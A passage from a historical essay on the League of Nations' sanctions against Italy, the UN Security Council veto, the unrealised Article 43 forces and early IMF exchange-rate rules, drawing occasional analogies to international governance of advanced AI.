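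Members left out the goods that an invading army most needed. In mid-October the committee was still putting off coal, petrol, crude steel, pig iron and copper for further study, according to another press report, *The Sanctions*. It mostly banned items whose supply League members controlled, whereas Italy could have bought oil from the United States and coal from Germany. Even so, some of the choices were odd, such as aluminium, which Winston Churchill said was almost the only metal that Italy produced beyond its own needs, as quoted in TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*.

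In November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. His government publicly disowned the idea a month later. *Oil Sanctions*, a press report from that month, described how the committee postponed its discussion while the British Cabinet considered the question. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, worked out a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Public anger in Britain forced Hoare to resign, but the members never imposed an oil embargo.

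Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage through the canal even in wartime, and closing it would probably have meant war with Italy. No League body could have ordered Britain to close it.

Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and members lifted the sanctions on 15 July. Whether a wider embargo would have stopped the invasion is still open to argument. In *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), Ristuccia used Italian industrial data to estimate the effects of such an embargo. He found that industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal, but that Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo if it included the heavy residual products of refining. In a working paper, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, he describes a failed compromise that left the League destroyed and Italy on Germany's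 side.

### Was the voting rule to blame?

The League's defenders can point out that the unanimity rule did not protect Italy from condemnation, since Italy's vote did not count and nearly every other member agreed. Majority voting would have changed little, because the governments that refused to embargo oil or close the Suez Canal did so by choice. Britain and France did not want to fight Italy, whose help they wanted against Germany.

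Smith's dissertation *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, based on Cabinet and Foreign Office papers, argues that Britain "consciously, if reluctantly" took the lead, and that the League would probably not have imposed sanctions otherwise. British policy therefore largely determined both the sanctions and their limits. The Secretariat's 1936 handbook claimed that unanimity had not been an obstacle in practice, but the Council's 1931 vote on Manchuria makes that harder to accept. Governments also tend not to propose measures they know another member will block, so the number of failed votes understates the effect of the unanimity rule.

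Even if great-power policy caused the League's failures, its design was still flawed, because a League that worked only when Britain and France wanted it to had little authority over them. The founders of the United Nations drew a similar lesson and gave five states a veto in exchange for a Security Council whose decisions bind all other members.

The League did better on less dangerous subjects. It had standing organisations for health, transport, refugees and the control of narcotics. In 1933 and 1934 a League commission governed Leticia, a territory disputed by Colombia and Peru, until the two countries made peace. The League also ran the Saar and supervised Danzig, both of which the Treaty of Versailles had taken from Germany.

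States accepted more League authority when it applied to others, as the protection of minorities shows. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and several other mostly new or enlarged states had to guarantee equal rights to their racial, religious and linguistic minorities, while Britain and France accepted no League supervision of their own. The states that gave these guarantees could not change them without the consent of a majority of the League Council, and a Council member could take them to the international court over a breach. Members of a minority could petition the League, but only a Council member could formally raise a complaint with the Council.

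### The League and the six powers

The Covenant did not give the League the sole right to any activity. Article 8 came closest to a binding limit. The Council was to draft plans for reducing armaments, and once governments had adopted them, no state could exceed its limit without the Council's consent. Such a limit resembles a cap on computing power, but governments had to agree to it first, and they never adopted a general plan.

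Under Article 17 of the Covenant, the League would invite a non-member involved in a dispute to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute. If the non-member refused and attacked a member, it would face the same sanctions as under Article 16, which depended on each government's willingness to apply them.

The League could find against a dissenting great power without counting its vote, as it did with Japan and Italy, but it could not make that power obey, and enforcement was limited to whatever members chose to do. It had no system of inspection, because members had refused the French request for checks and relied on governments to report their own armaments.

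Members could leave the League easily. Under Article 1 a member could withdraw on two years' notice if it had fulfilled its obligations, but nobody enforced the condition, and five states left while still owing contributions. The membership list in the US State Department edition contains 63 states, of which 17 withdrew. The League expelled only the Soviet Union, in December 1939, after it attacked Finland. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose conduct most needed restraint, had all given notice by the end of 1937.

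## The Security Council: binding decisions and the veto

Under the League, each government judged for itself whether another state had broken the rules, and its Council could only advise on the use of force. Fifty governments signed the United Nations Charter at San Francisco on 26 June 1945 and gave both decisions to a Security Council of eleven members. China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States took permanent seats. The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, elects the others to two-year terms. There were six elected seats at first, and there have been ten since an amendment took effect in 1965.

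### How the Council binds other states

The Council's authority rests on six articles of the Charter. *The Security Council*, a chapter from an early United Nations yearbook, summarises most of them. Members accept in Article 24 that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace, and in Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order members to cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers those measures inadequate, it can take action by air, sea or land forces (Article 42). Under Article 48 it decides whether all members or only some must take part.

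A sanctions resolution binds every UN member without ratification, including governments that voted against it or had no seat on the Council. Article 103 of the Charter ranks this duty above any other treaty, and the Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not apply to enforcement measures. Leaving the veto aside, such a rule would score 0.66 on the pooling scale of Hooghe and colleagues, compared with 0.08 for the League Council's advice on using force. The Council can also investigate disputes and recommend settlements, but members are free to ignore these recommendations.

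### The exemption for five states

Article 27 of the UN Charter largely protects the permanent members from being bound against their will. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early voting, records that the original rule required seven votes for any decision and that, except on procedure, those seven had to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council now needs nine votes out of fifteen. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, so only a vote against counts as a veto.

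A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions or force, even against itself. The League could condemn Japan and Italy because their votes did not count, but the Security Council cannot order sanctions against Russia, China or the United States unless the accused government lets the resolution pass.

A permanent member can also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural, and then veto the proposal itself. In May 1948 the Soviet Union used this "double veto" to stop the Council from appointing a subcommittee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The double veto does not always work. In September 1950 the Council treated an invitation for a representative of the Communist government in Beijing to attend its meetings as procedural, so the invitation passed although two permanent members voted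 against it.

Each of the five permanent members can block any Charter amendment that would remove these privileges. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five.

### How the great powers got the veto

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the plan for the new organisation at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. They agreed that the great powers should be able to block enforcement. The Soviet delegates also wanted a great power to be able to vote on disputes in which it was involved, but the Americans and British disagreed. President Franklin Roosevelt then proposed a compromise, which Churchill and Stalin accepted at Yalta in February 1945. Under it, a great power would abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes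 but keep its veto on enforcement.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union required the veto, though people often remember it as a Soviet demand. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's Secretary of State, recalled in his memoirs that he had told senators in 1944 that the veto was in the plan mainly for America's sake, and that the government would not stay in the organisation a day without it. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that Hull's successor, Edward Stettinius, told the American delegation at San Francisco that the Yalta formula had been Roosevelt's own preference. Some delegates disliked it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg accepted the formula only because he had to, and Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, was willing to agree to it but not to say that he believed in it.

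The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945. It had refused the Covenant, which contained much weaker obligations, partly for fear of being drawn into foreign wars. Another world war had since changed American opinion, but the veto also helped. It met Lodge's old objection by ensuring that no international body could send American soldiers anywhere without the American government's agreement.

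Many smaller states were willing to accept a veto on sanctions but objected to a veto on conciliation. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, pointed out that one great power with no part in a dispute could block a peaceful settlement that the ten other Council members and both parties wanted. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* reported this argument to Australia's acting prime minister. Delegates also sent the great powers a questionnaire asking exactly what the veto covered.

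The Soviet answer nearly wrecked the conference. According to a further cable from Forde and Evatt (1945), the Soviet ambassador told the other great powers on 1 June that the veto applied even to discussing a dispute. Stalin gave up that claim a few days later, after an American envoy appealed to him in Moscow. The four governments sponsoring the conference then announced that no state could veto discussion. They kept the veto over investigations and recommendations, arguing that these could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

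Australia wanted to confine the veto to enforcement. It also wanted to stop a single great power from blocking Charter amendments, as a survey by Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) explains. In a cable of 11 June, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), Evatt predicted that most countries would give way on the veto "under great pressure" and trust that the rule could be improved later. He added that improvement was unlikely because amendments could also be vetoed.

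Two days later the amendment on peaceful settlement lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba were among its supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although Evatt reported that they had declared support for Australia's general position. If all 15 abstainers had voted for the amendment, the result would have been 25 to 20, still short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The committee then adopted the great powers' text by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

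The great powers had made clear that there would be no Charter without the veto. On 26 May one American official warned that they might seem to be delivering an ultimatum, and Leo Pasvolsky, who handled the voting question for the delegation, replied that he saw no alternative. Senator Tom Connally later described tearing up a copy of the Charter in front of the delegates to show what defeating the veto would mean. Evatt promised his government that Australia would protest to the end but would not endanger the Charter. In 1946 several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure, so not everyone would have accepted Evatt's account of their motives.

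### Who gave up what

Pasvolsky told his colleagues that the only realistic alternative to the Yalta formula was unanimity on the League's model, which would have paralysed the organisation. Compared with that, small states gave up a lot. Any member of the League Council could block a decision, but an elected member of the Security Council cannot do so alone, and the 178 of today's 193 UN members that are without a seat at any time have no vote there. The great powers gave up far less. China's delegates insisted that the sponsors' statement describe the veto as nothing new, because permanent members of the League Council had always had one.

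Elected members do have some power as a group. Any decision needs nine votes, so seven of the ten elected members can block a proposal that all five permanent members support. But in 1945 most UN members agreed to obey a council that could not take enforcement action if any one of its five permanent members voted against it.

Resolution 1540 shows how far the Council can go when those five agree. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several governments. The resolution declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It required every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring them, to secure dangerous materials and to control exports. Governments normally accept such duties by treaty, but here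 the Council's fifteen members imposed them on all 191 UN member states.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. This is probably the best evidence from the Council's history that a shock can quickly produce binding rules for the whole world.

However, neither resolution bound a great power against its will. Both dealt with private groups and did not limit the permanent members' own arsenals. India and Pakistan, among others, questioned the Council's right to legislate for all states, although Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for Resolution 1540. Each government writes its own laws to carry out that resolution, and the committee overseeing it collects reports but has no right to inspect. Similarly, the Council might one day forbid private companies to train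 very large AI models while leaving the American and Chinese governments free to train their own.

### When the five disagree

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). In the Assembly debate that followed, China's delegate blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). In March 2024 Russia had vetoed a similar draft on North Korea, ending the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on that country. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its own means of finding out who was breaking them.

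A veto can also end an existing operation. For 35 years the UN had kept a peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, which Morocco claims. On 30 October 2026, a day before the mission's mandate ran out, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have replaced it with a political mission and backed Moroccan sovereignty. Russia's own draft would have extended the existing mission for a year. It failed with three votes for, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto, as Lederer (2026) noted in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mission ended, although both drafts would have kept some kind of UN presence.

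The expiry date made this possible. One permanent member can end a mandate that needs renewal by vetoing the renewal, but can also keep an open-ended mandate going by vetoing any decision to stop it. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement with Iran, used the veto to make sanctions easier to restore. After a complaint that Iran had broken the agreement, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could bring them back. They returned in September 2025, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. Anyone who wanted a project's powers to outlast the fear that created it would also have to choose whether those powers should expire unless renewed or continue until the Council ended them.

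Permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 265 proposals by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a count by an independent website on the Council's procedure. They cast at least three more in September and October.

| Permanent member | On new members | On peace and security | Total | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
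| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 260 | 320 | 88 |

Britain and France last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft about the American invasion of Panama, according to the UN's list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*. Vetoes outnumber blocked drafts because several states can veto the same one. A vote against a draft does not count as a veto if the draft would have failed anyway, as the UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. No list includes the drafts that governments never put to a vote, which was also true under the League's unanimity rule.

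### The Assembly's attempts to restrain the veto

In April 1949 the General Assembly asked the permanent members to treat a list of decisions as procedural and to seek agreement on when to use the veto. Four of them had sponsored the request, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. In October the five agreed only to consult one another before important decisions. In 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had already rejected any amendment of the Charter, according to the Australian delegation's report to its government from the United Nations.

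Since 26 April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Liechtenstein proposed this rule, which aims to make vetoes more politically damaging to those who cast them and eventually discourage their use, according to *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026). The debate does not override the veto, and it need not lead to any decision.

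The rule has not made vetoes rarer. The UN library lists 17 vetoed drafts from the day the Assembly adopted the rule to 18 September 2025, compared with eight in an equal period before it. Eight of the 17 concerned the war in Gaza, so the increase can't fairly be attributed to the rule, but there is little sign that the prospect of a debate deterred any vetoes. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said in October 2026 that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

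In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston (2026) argues that the General Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the Western Sahara mission's work. The Assembly can recommend and organise, but it cannot order states to accept a mission or apply sanctions.

### Whether the veto was worth its price

The veto's critics argue that it made the Council useless in the cases that mattered most. They can point to several in which a permanent member accused of using force unlawfully stopped the Council from acting on the accusation. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France vetoed two drafts about Israel's attack on Egypt, which they joined the next day. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft about its own intervention in Hungary, and it did the same over Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980. The United States vetoed a draft about its invasion of Grenada in 1983, and Russia vetoed one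 about its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Defenders of the veto reply that enforcement against a great power would amount to a major war. Connally told the Assembly in 1946 that a Council decision against the determined opposition of permanent members "would mean war, not peace". Without a veto, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have stayed out or left, as Japan, Germany and Italy left the League. No permanent member has ever withdrawn from the UN. It is hard to know how much of that is due to the veto, since membership also places few burdens on a great power. But the American and Soviet positions in 1945 leave little doubt that the two countries would not both have joined a Council without a veto.

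This defence is persuasive for force and sanctions, but much less so for everything else. Sixty of the 320 vetoes blocked new members, whose admission carried no risk of enforcement against anyone. The drafts on Iran in 2026 and North Korea in 2024 concerned experts who would write reports. Australia's amendment would have protected the great powers from enforcement while freeing the Council to investigate and conciliate. The "chain of events" argument is the best answer to the amendment, but a great power could still have stopped the chain by vetoing enforcement. The United States also came to see the veto as dangerous in atomic matters, and in 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch demanded that no state be able to veto the punishment of violations.

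### The Council and the six powers

Members gave up most of their right to use force but kept the right to self-defence. Regional organisations need the Council's authorisation for enforcement, except for action against the defeated enemies of the Second World War. The Council has no sole right to develop or own anything.

The Council has much more power over outsiders than the League had. Nearly every state is a UN member, and the Council can create new duties for all of them without asking each to ratify. In principle, it could find that advanced AI threatened the peace and ban training above a threshold everywhere, in a single vote. But this power isn't enough to make the hopes for an exclusive project realistic, because the United States and China could each veto the ban, or later block any attempt to enforce it against themselves. MacAskill's design for an international project would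 give the United States a similar power to block decisions.

The Council can order a state to accept inspections without getting that state's consent each time, but any of the five permanent members can veto the order. The Council therefore cannot impose inspections on a permanent member against its government's will.

The Charter contains no withdrawal clause, but the San Francisco conference accepted that a member could leave in exceptional circumstances. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and came back the following year. A permanent member has less reason to leave, because it can veto any order addressed to it.

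The Council can impose sanctions that bind every member, which the League never could. The Charter's founders also meant the Council to be able to call on members' armed forces under Article 43, but governments never concluded the agreements needed to supply them.

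## The UN armed forces that Article 43 promised

By promising troops, the Charter came closer than any earlier treaty to the international force that France had requested in 1919. Joseph Paul-Boncour, who reported on the enforcement articles at San Francisco, called the promise "a great historic act". But the Charter left the force's size, location and terms to later agreements, which governments never concluded.

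### What members undertook

Under Article 43, every UN member undertakes to make armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, available to the Security Council when it calls for them, but only "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". Each agreement would set the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the facilities the member would provide. The Council was to open negotiations as soon as possible, and each state would then ratify its agreement under its own constitution. The Council therefore can't order a member's soldiers anywhere until that member has ratified an agreement.

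The next four articles describe how the Council would use the forces. Before the Council calls up troops from a state that has no seat on it, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about their use (Article 44). Members would keep air force units ready for urgent action (Article 45). A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would help the Council plan operations (Article 46). The Committee would also have "strategic direction" of the forces, but Article 47 left questions of command to be "worked out subsequently". Until the agreements came into force, the five permanent members would consult one another about joint action (Article 106).

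### The Committee's report of April 1947

The Military Staff Committee first met in London on 3 February 1946, and the Council soon asked it to study Article 43. Progress was slow, and a year later the Council gave it until 30 April 1947 to recommend basic principles. The Committee submitted 41 draft articles by the deadline. The five delegations agreed on 25 of them and disagreed on 14. The Soviet Union accepted the remaining two, on the force's overall strength, on condition that the others accepted its view of contributions. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a study of the Council's practice, reprints the draft articles with notes on which delegations accepted each one.

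The agreed articles left governments with a great deal of control. The force would consist of units from members' ordinary armies, navies and air forces. Each government would keep exclusive command of its units until the Council called on them. Even then, officers the government had appointed would lead them under its own military discipline, and could communicate directly with it "on all matters". Nobody would urge a member to enlarge its forces to contribute. The permanent members would supply most of the troops at first.

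The negotiations stopped mainly because the permanent members disagreed about their own contributions. The Soviet Union wanted all five to provide forces of equal size and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country could send more aircraft and another more infantry. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that this would give some powers an advantage and let them use the UN force for their own ends. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, points out that equal contributions would also have kept the force small, because France and China could not contribute much. Scholars disagree about whether keeping the force small was the main Soviet purpose.

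The delegations also disagreed about where the troops could be. The United States, Britain and China wanted a general guarantee that UN forces could cross members' territory and use their available bases. The Soviet text did not mention bases, and Gromyko told the Council that providing them "inevitably affects the sovereignty of states". When the Council was not using the troops, the same three governments would have let each contributor station its units anywhere it had a legal right to be. The Soviet Union feared that Western forces at overseas bases would encircle it, so it wanted all units kept at home except those occupying former enemy countries.

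The Soviet Union wanted the troops to go home within 30 to 90 days after an operation unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four permanent members wanted them to leave "as soon as possible", on a date set by the Council. The difference mattered because of the veto. Any permanent member could send the troops home under the Soviet text by vetoing an extension, but could keep them in place under the other proposal by vetoing every date.

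The Soviet Union was alone against the other four on nine of the 14 disputed articles. On the other five, the divisions followed Cold War lines less closely. China and France wanted members to be able to take back their units in self-defence or a national emergency, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not accept this. France agreed with the Soviet Union about supplying the troops and with Britain about appointing separate commanders for land, sea and air. It also had its own proposals on bases and the location of forces.

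### The deadlock in the Council

The Council began its debate on 4 June 1947. The American delegate, Herschel Johnson, said that the UN was not a world government and so could not have a permanent army like a nation's. He wanted members' contingents to form a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *138th meeting* (1947). During June the Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles, with a few amendments, and then turned to the disputed article on equal or comparable contributions.

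On 25 June the Council asked the Committee for provisional estimates of the total force. The American, British and French officers replied five days later, according to a Harvard Crimson column of news briefs, *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution*. The Soviet officers refused to give numbers before the Council had settled the principles, but they submitted an estimate by the end of July. The Soviet figures below come from Geib, who gives none for the categories marked with a dash.

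| | United States | Britain, with China agreeing | France | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 20 divisions | 8–12 divisions | 16 divisions | 125,000 men |
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 | – |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 | 5–6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18–24 | 24 |
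| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 | – |

An American division had about 14,000 men at full strength, so the Soviet ground force would have equalled about nine such divisions. Britain's estimate for bombers, cruisers and destroyers was almost the same as the Soviet one. The United States differed most from the others, proposing three times as many aircraft as Britain or France did.

The Council could not agree on contributions and never discussed the other disputed articles. It last debated the report on 15 July 1947, then gave up because the Committee's members disagreed. The Committee spent another year trying to reconcile the estimates. Its chairman, the Soviet general A. Ph. Vasiliev, then told the Council that the Committee could make no further progress until the Council settled the disputed principles (Vasiliev (1948), in *Letter dated 2 July 1948*). The subject stayed on the Council's list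 of pending business until 1997.

### Cold War or reluctance?

The obvious explanation is the Cold War. Geib stresses that the United States could count on a friendly majority in the UN, whereas the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted and relied on the veto and a strict reading of the Charter. The two governments therefore viewed a large force based around the world very differently. *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin 2024) notes that historians have also suggested that states did not want to surrender control of their troops.

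In December 1945, before the deadlock, the United States passed the United Nations Participation Act, which let the President negotiate an agreement with the Council, subject to approval by Congress. Once Congress had approved it, the President could send the agreed forces at the Council's call without asking Congress again, though the Act gave no authority to send more. This conceded more than Lodge's reservation of 1919, which would have required Congress to decide every case. The Act is some evidence that Congress was willing to give up control over each use of a limited force, but Congress had not yet seen how large the force would be and could have rejected any figure it disliked.

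The US Army wanted to keep its share small. In September 1947 Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, its representative on the Military Staff Committee, recommended two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 men, in a secret memorandum to Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, titled *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway, 1947). He warned that once Congress had approved the contingent and the Council had called it up, it would be "beyond our power to employ elsewhere", even if national interests required it.

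Ridgway also wanted to send as many as two divisions so that the United States would keep more control over them. Two divisions would form a corps under a senior American general who answered directly to Washington, subject only to operational control by an Allied commander-in-chief. A single division might come under a Russian, and he thought American public opinion might then force its withdrawal. The fear of a Russian commander was specific to the Cold War, but a state could worry about losing the use of its troops under any international command.

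The 1990s provide a better test because the Cold War was over. Russia became the permanent member most enthusiastic about Article 43. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the Council start negotiations, and the UN's special committee on peacekeeping endorsed the idea. But the United States and Britain were hesitant, and the Council did nothing. Levin thinks the Council could open negotiations today by a procedural vote, which permanent members cannot veto.

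The Cold War probably explains why the talks collapsed in 1947. With better relations, the five permanent members might well have signed agreements, since they had already agreed on most of the articles. But the experience of the 1990s suggests that reluctance to give up control was a separate obstacle. By then the United States could lead coalitions with the Council's approval, so it had little reason to accept an arrangement that gave it less control.

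### What the UN used instead

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, when the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and could not veto its decisions. The Council recommended that members help South Korea, and in July it asked the United States to name a commander for the forces members sent. President Harry Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, who took orders from Washington. Members decided for themselves whether to send troops, much as the League's members had decided whether to apply sanctions.

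The Soviet delegate returned in August, and in November the General Assembly tried to prepare for future vetoes. Its "Uniting for Peace" resolution recommended that every member keep units trained and ready for UN service. The Council or the Assembly could request these units, but the resolution did not oblige members to send them. The Assembly also rejected a draft that recommended using Article 106 until the agreements were ready.

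Peacekeeping developed separately and required much less of states. In 1948 the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, proposed a UN Guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men to protect missions and supervise votes. The Soviet Union attacked the plan as illegal, and other governments had doubts. Lie later wrote that many of them found an internationally recruited police force too radical. The UN instead got an unarmed field service that ran transport and communications.

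The Assembly authorized the first armed peacekeeping force, which went to Egypt during the Suez Crisis of 1956. Peacekeepers generally need the consent of the states where they serve. When Egypt withdrew its consent in 1967, the UN removed the force, and war between Egypt and Israel followed within weeks. UN staff manage peacekeeping missions, a military task that the Charter did not foresee for them. Governments volunteer troops for each mission but have no vote on how the Council uses them unless they hold a seat there, and in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors did. Article 44 would have given contributors a say even without a seat.

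For major combat, the Council has authorised willing states to act. In November 1990 it allowed members to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in March 2011 to protect civilians in Libya. Levin counts these two operations and Korea as the only peace enforcement the Council has authorised. The participating states or their regional organisations keep command. During the Gulf War, the United States opposed putting the coalition under the Military Staff Committee.

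The Committee still exists and met 33 times in 2023, mostly to review peacekeeping missions, but it has never directed any forces. Levin concludes that Articles 43 to 47 are probably still legally in force.

### If governments had signed

Even if every government had signed an agreement in 1948 and the force had been as large as the Americans wanted, the Security Council could not have used it against a permanent member, which would have vetoed the decision. That member's chief of staff would also have sat on the committee planning the operation, and some of the troops would have come from that member's own forces.

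Even without a veto, the force would have been too small to fight a great power. Geib puts the American proposal at about 300,000 men, while the Soviet armed forces had nearly three million in 1948, according to figures Nikita Khrushchev gave in 1960. On the first day of the Council's debate, the Belgian delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, said that the Committee's scheme excluded aggression by a great power, and that only such wars were likely to break the peace of the world.

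If the Article 43 agreements had been in force when Korea was invaded, the Soviet boycott would have let the Security Council call up contingents that members were obliged to provide. The Military Staff Committee, which included a Soviet general, would then have been responsible for the strategic direction of the war. The United States seems unlikely to have fought on those terms, so the agreements might have made it harder to respond to the invasion.

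The Article 43 forces would have helped most when the permanent members agreed to act but no government wanted to send troops. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council authorised a force of 5,500, and governments took months to supply it. Agreements under Article 43 could have made those troops available much sooner, if the Council had been willing to call on them.

If its permanent members agreed, the Security Council could authorise force against a secret data centre that was breaking a ban on training advanced AI, but it would then have to find a government willing to carry out the attack. A treaty that promised enforcement to an exclusive AI project but left the terms for later would have the same weakness. The UN's negotiations over the Article 43 forces had stalled barely two years after the signing of the Charter. Chatham House's idea of drafting crisis measures early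 but postponing enforcement runs a similar risk. The kill switches in MacAskill's design would be safer in this respect if the founders installed them before the project began training.

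## The IMF's authority over exchange rates, 1945 to 1971

The treaty that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) limited its members' control over the official exchange rates of their currencies, which governments had long set for themselves. Forty-four governments negotiated the treaty at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, and it took effect on 27 December 1945. A member that wanted to change its rate by more than a small amount had to ask the Fund first, and the Fund could refuse by a majority of the votes. No member could veto the decision, whereas the UN Charter let each great power block any enforcement order it opposed.

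### Why exchange rates became a common concern

When a government devalues, it lowers the official value of its currency, which makes the country's exports cheaper abroad and its imports more expensive at home. In a depression this can shift unemployment to its trading partners, which then have a reason to devalue too. Britain abandoned the gold standard in September 1931, and many countries followed. In 1933 and 1934 the United States cut the dollar's gold value by about 41%. France did not devalue until 1936 and went through falling prices and a long slump.

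Devaluation also hurt anyone who held the currency as a reserve. Twenty-four central banks held 42% of their reserves in foreign currencies in 1928 and only 8% in 1932, according to League of Nations figures reproduced in Pressnell's *What Went Wrong?* (1997). Governments that ran short of gold turned to tariffs and exchange controls. According to an official IMF history, Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury expected governments to do the same after the war unless countries could economise on gold.

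Many economists now think that leaving the gold standard in the 1930s helped countries recover, and that trade barriers did more of the damage than devaluation. The IMF's founders judged devaluation more harshly. In their report for 1950–51, the IMF's directors wrote that the exchange policies of that decade had served to "unload on other countries the curse of deflation".

### Keynes's Clearing Union and White's Stabilisation Fund

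The economist John Maynard Keynes, who advised the Treasury, wrote the British plan. His *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (1942) described a bank for central banks. Countries would settle their trade balances through accounts in a new unit called bancor. A country in deficit could overdraw its account up to a quota based on its pre-war trade, and a country in surplus would build up credit. Members would need permission from a Governing Board to change their currency's value in bancor, except for small devaluations by debtors. The Board's other powers over a member would grow with the size of that member's balance.

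| Member's balance | What followed |
|---|---|
| Debit above a quarter of its quota, on average for a year | It could devalue by up to 5% a year without permission |
| Debit rising above half | The Board could require a devaluation, controls on capital leaving the country and the surrender of some gold |
| Debit above three-quarters, on average for a year | The Board could ask for remedies and, after two years, declare the member in default |
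| Credit above half, on average for a year | The member had to discuss remedies but made the final decision itself |

Both creditors and debtors would pay 1% a year on the part of their balance above a quarter of their quota, and another 1% on the part above half. With a quota of 100 million bancor and an average balance of 70 million, a country would pay 1% of 45 million plus 1% of 20 million, or 650,000 bancor. The charge was mild, and it was the only pressure on a creditor that did not want to change its policies.

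Keynes doubted that governments would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except in "a single act of creation", made possible by the unity and hope that victory would bring. This resembles the argument that a catastrophe would make an exclusive AI project possible, although Keynes was counting on hope rather than fear.

White's Stabilisation Fund would lend from a pool of gold and currencies that members had paid in. Pressnell puts its resources at about a third of what Keynes's plan implied. The Fund would fix exchange rates, and a member could change its rate only if a majority approved and its economy was in "fundamental disequilibrium". The Bank of England's *The International Monetary Fund* contrasts Keynes's automatic access to credit with White's supervised access. In the 1943 draft, important operations needed 80% of the votes, which gave the United States a veto.

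White's plan gave an international body more control over exchange rates and lending, while Keynes's gave it more control over countries deep in debt and a little over creditors. Each plan suited its government's prospects, because Britain expected to need credit after the war and the United States expected to supply it. Keynes was also alarmed at the idea of giving wide discretion to a new body with no traditions to guide it.

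The compromise of April 1944 kept White's structure but reduced the Fund's discretion. In June, at a preparatory meeting in Atlantic City, the Americans accepted a British clause that, in Pressnell's account, affirmed a country's ultimate sovereignty over its exchange rate.

### What Article IV required

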